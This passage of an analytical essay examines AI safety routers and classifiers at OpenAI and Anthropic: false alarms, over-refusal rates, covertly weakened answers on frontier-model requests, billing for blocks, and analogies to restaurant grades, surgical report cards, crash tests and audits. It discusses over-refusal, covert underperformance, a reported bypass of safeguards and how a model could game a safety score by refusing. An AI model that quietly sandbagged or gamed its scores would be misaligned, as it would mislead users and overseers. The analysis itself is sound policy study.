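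One user's test suggests that the router caught harmless messages. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the pseudonymous Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges. A plain request to condense the last reply stayed with the chosen model, but the same request with a compliment and a pet name for the chatbot went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". One user's conversations cannot show how often this happened to other people.

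OpenAI has acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms because the messages it is looking for are so rare. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier catches 450 of those 500 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other messages, it will divert about 5,000 harmless messages along with the 450. Most of the people it moves will therefore feel, correctly, that they were misjudged.

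The people in real distress probably got better answers. In the same post, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists compared responses to difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model that many of the complaining subscribers wanted to keep. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had also picked hard cases, so the result does not apply to harmless messages that the router moved by mistake.

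### How OpenAI changed course

OpenAI changed the router within a week of Turley's statement. According to its *Model Release Notes*, from 3 October it sent sensitive messages to the updated GPT-5 Instant instead of a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said that Instant now handled them just as well and would answer more quickly. The change suited users who wanted faster answers and may also have saved money. The figures in OpenAI's later post compare the updated model with GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-5, but not with GPT-5 Thinking, so they do not show whether Instant handled sensitive messages as well as the reasoning model.

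In December, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had removed its general router for free users and those on the $5 plan, and suggested that users' dislike of waiting was a likely reason. That router mainly decided which questions needed a reasoning model, so removing it does not mean that OpenAI stopped diverting sensitive messages.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant, the two models in the original dispute, from ChatGPT on the same day in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought it back for paying subscribers and most people use ChatGPT for free.

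It is unclear whether the safety router still operates. The release notes run to August 2026 and do not mention it after October 2025. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, OpenAI described a different method: training its models to notice risk building up over a conversation and giving them short notes about dangerous moments in earlier ones. A company whose default model handles distress well has less need to switch distressed users to another model, which they might resent.

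Customers influenced how the models talk. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses", and in March it said an update with fewer caveats directly reflected user feedback. But the May changes suggest that models can be made safer without annoying people. OpenAI reported large improvements on its hardest test conversations, including a 39% improvement in safe responses on suicide and self-harm across separate conversations. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the safety notes.

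### Anthropic's fallbacks

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but with stronger safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, because it judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For the public version, it built classifiers to keep the model away from the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what happens to a request in its apps:

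1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results.
2. If none of them flags it, Fable answers.
3. If one does, the app normally sends the request to a less capable Opus model, tells the user, and labels the answer with that model's name.
4. Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

Customers can turn off the automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead of reaching Fable. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude get a refusal for flagged requests unless they set up the fallback themselves.

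Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It admitted making them stricter than ideal, and it had set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back to another model. The fallback rate would therefore vary widely by user, from what might be zero for a novelist to almost every session for a biologist. Because the switch lasts, a session flagged at its third message could get its next 17 answers from Opus, whereas ChatGPT's router would have diverted only one.

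Outside testers triggered the filters far more often than the average user because they ask hard scientific and technical questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their results. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. Fable refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

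Anthropic could lose traffic from an outside router because of these refusals. On graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable at 93.18% (second place) when Opus answered the blocked questions, and at 55.56% (94th place) when each block counted as a failure. Fable's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A router that used only the overall score would keep sending science questions to Fable, and customers without a fallback would get refusals. A router that scored each subject separately would send those questions to a competitor.

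Anthropic also began to require that all Fable traffic be stored for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning tests under that rule. A router would have to exclude Fable for customers who insist on zero data retention.

### The limits that customers could not see

Anthropic originally treated requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building training systems, differently from other requests. Fable would still answer, but with some of its ability held back, and the user would not be told. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document published with the model and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

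The policy drew fierce criticism, some of it from AI safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calling the policy "appalling". It also quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. His objection concerned competition as well as honesty, because the filter also hindered Anthropic's rivals.

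The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus, as they did for biology and cybersecurity. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, and that hiding the limits had let it make them narrower and ship quickly with few false alarms.

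So the customers got Anthropic to be open about the restriction, probably with more false alarms as a result, but the restriction stayed. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Arena's voters punish refusals, but many of these users evidently thought a secretly weakened answer was worse than an open refusal.

By making its limits visible, Anthropic also gave its competitors a chance to win the requests it turned away. A customer who gets a refusal with a reason can have a router send the request to another company's model, whereas one who gets a quietly weakened answer may blame the question or never notice.

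### Filters that tightened and filters that loosened

The US government soon pushed in the opposite direction from most customers. On 12 June it put export controls on Fable and Mythos, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July.

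Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had found in tests that several weaker models, including some of its competitors', could do everything in Amazon's report. If so, the new classifier may have prevented little harm. But Anthropic had just lost nearly three weeks of Fable's sales, a much heavier penalty than complaints from programmers.

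According to the blog rentierdigital.xyz, when BridgeBench, a small coding benchmark, retested Fable after its return, 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus and scored zero, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Opus may well have solved some of those tasks, so the score measured how often the filter intervened.

Five weeks later Anthropic loosened the biology filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in much more detail and asking internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork should now usually get an answer from Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular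 design still go to Opus, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

The rules for later models follow what each model can do. These are the fallbacks given in Anthropic's help pages, including *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

| Model | Flagged biology requests | Flagged cybersecurity requests | Flagged frontier-model requests |
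|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Anthropic added the biology and frontier-model filters to Opus 5.5 because the model was more capable than Opus 5. Anthropic could have kept its customers happier by leaving the filters out. On both models, it also blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which competitors could use as training data. These requests do not fall back to another model.

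### Who pays for a blocked request

When Claude Fable 5 launched, customers paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists no exceptions based on the subject of the request. If Opus answered the blocked request instead, the customer paid for that answer, with a discount so that switching models did not add to the cost.

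By September, Anthropic had changed the rule. It now charges for blocked requests in three categories: biology, frontier model development, and distillation, which means using a model's output to train a competing one. Blocks in other categories, such as cybersecurity, remain free if they come before any output. When a classifier interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the request and whatever the model had already written. The customer also pays for any answer from the fallback model, at that model's price.

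Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt "coordinated attacks on our safeguards". If refusals are free, an attacker can test the filters without paying. Anthropic says it chose these three categories because they have the lowest false positive rates, meaning that their classifiers wrongly flag the smallest shares of harmless requests, but it does not give the rates. As with distress on ChatGPT, if real attacks are rare enough, even a low rate could mean that most of the people charged had asked for nothing dangerous.

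The charge may also be too small to stop a serious attacker. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, so 10,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. The charge would deter attackers more if their requests were very long.

An ordinary customer could notice it more. Suppose a request has 10,000 tokens and the answer has 2,000, for which Fable charged $50 per million. Suppose also that Opus costs half as much and writes an answer of the same length, and leave out the discounts for switching. The customer would pay:

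| What happens | Cost of the request | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier flags it | 20 cents | Fable |
| The cybersecurity classifier blocks it | 10 cents | Opus |
| The biology classifier blocks it | 20 cents | Opus |
| The biology classifier blocks it, with no fallback set up | 10 cents | Nobody |

Anthropic loses half its revenue from a request when the cybersecurity classifier flags it by mistake. When the biology classifier makes the same error, the customer pays the full Fable price for an Opus answer, and Anthropic loses no revenue. It may even make more profit, since Opus is probably cheaper to run. Charging the full price therefore removes an immediate financial reason to reduce false alarms in biology.

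Subscriptions produce a similar result in a different way. A subscriber pays the same each month whichever model answers, so the company saves money when a false alarm moves a conversation to a model that is cheaper to run, as in Mahmood's model of a company that owns the router.

Losing customers costs a provider far more than either of these gains brings in. If each wrongly billed request brings in an extra 10 cents, losing one customer worth $2,000 a year in profit would cancel out the gain from 20,000 such requests. Being charged for a refusal probably makes customers angrier than the refusal alone, so the charge could strengthen the incentive to fix the filter. This depends on customers noticing the charge and being able to switch to another provider they like. A biologist who thinks Fable is much better than its competitors at everything else may put up with the charge.

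The choice of categories also gives Anthropic some reason to improve its classifiers. If it keeps to its rule of charging only where false alarms are rarest, it has to make the cybersecurity classifier more accurate before it can charge for those blocks. It could also refund any blocked request found harmless on review. Attackers would still pay, but Anthropic would no longer earn money from false alarms.

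### Better accuracy or commercial pressure

A company can cut fallbacks by 85% in two ways. It can train a better classifier, which flags fewer harmless requests while catching as many dangerous ones. Or it can make its existing classifier less sensitive, which pleases customers but lets more dangerous requests through.

Anthropic's account supports the first reading. The company said at launch that it would narrow the filters, and it retrained the biology classifier rather than just adjusting it. It kept blocking the research uses that laboratories would presumably pay the most for. It also extended the filter to Opus 5.5, which would have been unlikely if it were giving in to customers.

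But Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to loosen the filter. Goldman notes that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Prominent users were complaining, including Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Using a broad filter was also partly a commercial decision. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable by weeks or months, so the broad filter let it start selling the model sooner but made the model less useful to people who wanted to ask about biology.

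The two readings are compatible, because complaints can push a company into paying for a better classifier, which gives customers fewer false alarms without putting anyone else at risk. The danger comes when complaints continue after accuracy stops improving. Anthropic can also relieve that pressure without loosening the filter for everyone, by letting verified life science organisations use its models with fewer biology restrictions. The customers with the most to spend on biology then have less reason to oppose the public filter.

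The 85% figure is consistent with either reading. Suppose the old filter diverted 1,000 biology requests a day, 50 of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 150, an 85% reduction. If those 150 still include all 50 dangerous requests, the classifier has become much more accurate. If they include only 20, Fable now receives 30 more dangerous requests a day. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but doesn't say how many it misses.

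The most useful missing figure is the miss rate of the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests, including disguised ones. If both catch 98 out of 100, the improvement is real, but if the new one catches only 90, Anthropic has given up some safety for convenience. An outside group should choose the requests, since Anthropic could have trained the new classifier on any it wrote itself. Publishing only the totals would avoid showing attackers which requests the classifiers miss.

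Even a higher miss rate would not prove that customers had caused it, because Anthropic might have decided that the original filter was too cautious for the actual risk. Its records could help settle this. Commercial pressure did not determine the decision if the company set an acceptable miss rate before it saw the results and held back a popular change that failed to meet it, but probably did if the company moved the limit after cancellations rose. Comparing subjects would also help. Commercial pressure should loosen filters fastest where the most valuable customers complain, while better accuracy should loosen them first where harmless requests are easiest to recognise. Everyday health questions may well fit both descriptions, which makes the August change a poor test. Cybersecurity would be a better test, because many paying programmers hit that filter and defensive work is hard to tell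 from an attack.

OpenAI's move from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5 Instant needs the same kind of evidence. If clinicians compared the two models' answers to the same messages from distressed users, without knowing which model wrote which, and rated them equally, users would have gained speed without losing safety.

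## What published safety scores did in other markets

Nobody has yet run an experiment on how AI companies respond when their traffic depends on a safety score, but researchers have better evidence from older markets. Studies in Los Angeles, New York, Pennsylvania and the Indian state of Gujarat compared businesses that faced a new score, or a new way of producing one, with businesses that did not. In the American car market, a safety institute ran a crash test that carmakers had not prepared for.

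### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in their windows. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection results, sales tax records and hospital admissions to study what changed when restaurants began displaying the grades in January 1998.

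Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue on average than they would have with a B. The county's restaurants took in about $7.9 billion a year, or roughly $400,000 each, so an A was worth about $20,000 a year in revenue. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003.

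Inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers, so higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital admissions for food-related illness and found that the grade cards had cut them by 20%.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute this last result. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak in the mid-1990s, mainly from contaminated eggs, and it was already fading when the cards appeared. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella cases fell just as far. These are the reported cases per 100,000 people:

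| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California and found the same apparent benefit, although no county there had introduced grading during the period. The method also assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

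Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had still fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and Northern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, objects that Jin and Leslie's data begin in 1995, after the outbreak's peak, and that adding two earlier years removes the evidence of an effect.

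The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, since cases were falling before the cards existed. But the reanalysis cannot rule out a smaller benefit. Its estimate for mandatory grading is close to zero, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it could easily miss a real fall of 10%. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The evidence is therefore good that the cards changed what customers did and what inspectors recorded, but not that they made the food safer.

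A hygiene card in a restaurant window, like a router, brings the score to the point where somebody makes a choice. Showing the score there can affect what people choose. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert about poor conditions cut them by a further 9%.

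But a diner has to notice the sign and care about it, while a router applies the score to every request automatically. A score could therefore change a provider's revenue by much more than 5%. In the earlier two-model example, a small improvement in the harm rate moved all the traffic. However, diners have a strong reason to care about hygiene because they are the ones who get ill. A harmful AI answer often hurts someone other than the buyer, so buyers may choose a low safety weight.

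### Report cards for heart surgery

Leslie warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that health insurers graded by a report card might try to get the best grade even if the report card rewarded the wrong things. Experience with hospitals had already given reason to worry about this.

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but they could adjust only for what the records contained, and a surgeon who examines a patient often knows more than that.

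Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients who look similar in the records, but 80 have a 2% chance of dying after surgery and 20 have a 10% chance. The expected death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeons turn away ten of the sicker patients, the rate falls to 2.9%, although the surgeons' skill hasn't changed. If those ten each have a 20% chance of dying without the operation, the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients rises from 3.6 to 4.6.

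In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this behaviour in records from 1987 to 1994 of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They judged how ill patients were by their hospital spending and days in hospital in the previous year, then compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. Heart attack patients showed no such change. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The contrast suggests that surgeons had started to select healthier people for bypass operations. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

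The one clear benefit of the report cards was that sicker heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for good hospitals. Heart attack patients had more bypass operations overall, but the whole increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before. Costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Earlier studies of New York had found large improvements, but most had counted only the patients who received surgery.

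Refusing a borderline request resembles turning away a difficult patient, and routing risky requests to a safer model resembles sending sick patients to better hospitals. The main difference is that a safety test gives every model the same prompts, so a developer cannot choose easier prompts the way a surgeon can choose healthier patients. The tester can also add harmless prompts to catch over-refusal.

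That protection would disappear if an operator scored models only on the real requests they answered. A model could improve its record by refusing doubtful requests and leaving them to the fallback. Dranove and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by following all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. An operator could likewise track every request it sent to a model, including what happened to those the model refused.

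### The side of the car that nobody tested

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, introduced the small-overlap test. A car traveling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front end, so the impact bypasses the main structure that absorbs a frontal collision. By 2016, according to the driver-training company eDriving, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those had then earned the top rating, "good".

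IIHS then ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, performed well enough to earn a good rating. Gardner Business Media's *IIHS May Add "Small Overlap" Crash Test for Passenger Side* reports that three of the others earned the second-best rating, two were "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 was "poor".

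The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical from outside, but the crash-test barrier pushed much further into the passenger's side than the driver's. According to Just Auto, carmakers often strengthen the cabin with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness, and had probably done so only on the driver's side of these two models.

Unlike the score-only work in the economic illustration, the carmakers' changes made cars safer, but mostly for the driver, whose safety counted towards the score. In a later IIHS study, drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor, after adjustments for the type and weight of the vehicle and for who was driving. The study covered only the driver-side test because, as IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* notes, the passenger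 seat is often empty.

IIHS closed the gap by rating the passenger's side as well. It also made good protection there a condition of its top award, according to Gardner Business Media's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test*. Of the 13 midsize cars in the first group, 10 earned a good rating and none had a poor or marginal structure, according to AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. Because the seven SUVs were a different kind of vehicle, comparing the two groups does not measure how much carmakers improved in response.

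AI developers also know in advance what many public tests cover. A developer could train its model to refuse single harmful requests but leave it vulnerable in longer conversations, and a buyer would have as much trouble spotting that weakness as a driver would have spotting the Forester's.

The main difference between cars and AI models is how quickly they can be changed and tested. A carmaker can need years to redesign a vehicle, and every crash test destroys a car. A developer can change a model within days, and an operator can run hundreds of new prompts cheaply. The operator could therefore choose at random which kind of harm to test in each round, after the developer had released the model. If IIHS had tossed a coin to decide which side of a car to crash, a carmaker that strengthened only one side would have faced an even chance of a bad result. The operator would have to keep changing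 the tests, though, because a developer can patch each weakness almost as quickly as the operator finds it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, whereas restaurants do not choose their inspectors and carmakers do not choose who crash-tests their cars. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the regulator. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories in the study's comparison group paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

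Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 factories. They placed about half at random under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
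- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. This suggests that the new rules changed auditors' behaviour and didn't just attract more honest auditors.

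The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though by only 0.11 to 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an honest report. A safety threshold like the one in the economic illustration would give providers of the worst models little reason to improve them.

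Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. But the payments began at the same time for every factory under the new rules, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two groups.

The same conflict of interest arises in routing if providers hire the scorers whose results determine their traffic. A router's operator could copy the Gujarat rules by charging every provider the same small percentage of its sales, putting the money into a testing fund, and assigning scorers at random. A different scorer could repeat some of the tests with new prompts. An operator that also develops models would need someone else to run the fund.

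Safety scores are harder to check than chimney emissions, because a second reading of the same smoke is a good guide to the truth, while two safety tests may share the same blind spots. Scores also vary by chance. If a model's true attack success rate is 10%, two honestly reported tests of 200 random prompts each will typically differ by about 3 percentage points. Over 20 such models, the average difference will typically be only about 0.7 points, so a scorer that always reported 2 points too low would probably stand out. The operator should therefore judge scorers on many models at once, and it could repeat far more than 20% of the tests.

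### AI developers that choose their own evaluators

The same question has come up in the debate over AI regulation. An August 2026 article in Fortune complained that the public has no independent way to tell AI companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones, because the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing. Outside groups test released models, as the rankings described earlier show, but they see much less of what happens inside the companies.

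One proposal is to license private verifiers, which would compete to certify developers against safety outcomes the government chose. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests a voluntary version in which developers that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition would keep their standards up to date.

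AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far the idea of using verifiers to check AI developers has spread. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A California bill that offered protection from lawsuits failed this session. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

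One objection in the same essay is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these plans, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat trial supports this objection. Auditors there already needed a licence, had to renew it every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off any auditor who filed a false report. These rules had not stopped auditors from passing factories that broke the limits. A router that used certificates as a compliance filter would make a lenient verifier even more valuable to developers, because a certificate would bring in traffic as well as legal protection.

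Although Fathom is a nonprofit that backs private verifiers, its *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that only the government can set minimum standards for everyone, and that liability rules give any system of oversight its force. Yet in Gujarat, mandatory standards and serious penalties had little effect when the regulator could not trust the reports.

AI Frontiers proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer who underestimated the danger would lose its own money. Insurers may struggle to judge that danger, because CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' claims about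 safeguards. Insurers would therefore still need somebody to test the models, but they would have a reason to hire a strict tester.

The Gujarat trial suggests another option, in which verifiers stay private but the government assigns them and pays them from a fund that all developers support. Verifiers could no longer compete for clients, so bonuses for accuracy would have to replace some of the pressure that supporters expect from competition. The small number of companies would also be a problem. Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, while Connecticut will approve at most five verifiers. Because there are also only a handful of large developers, each verifier could expect to be assigned to the same developer again, and might hope for other work from it in the meantime.
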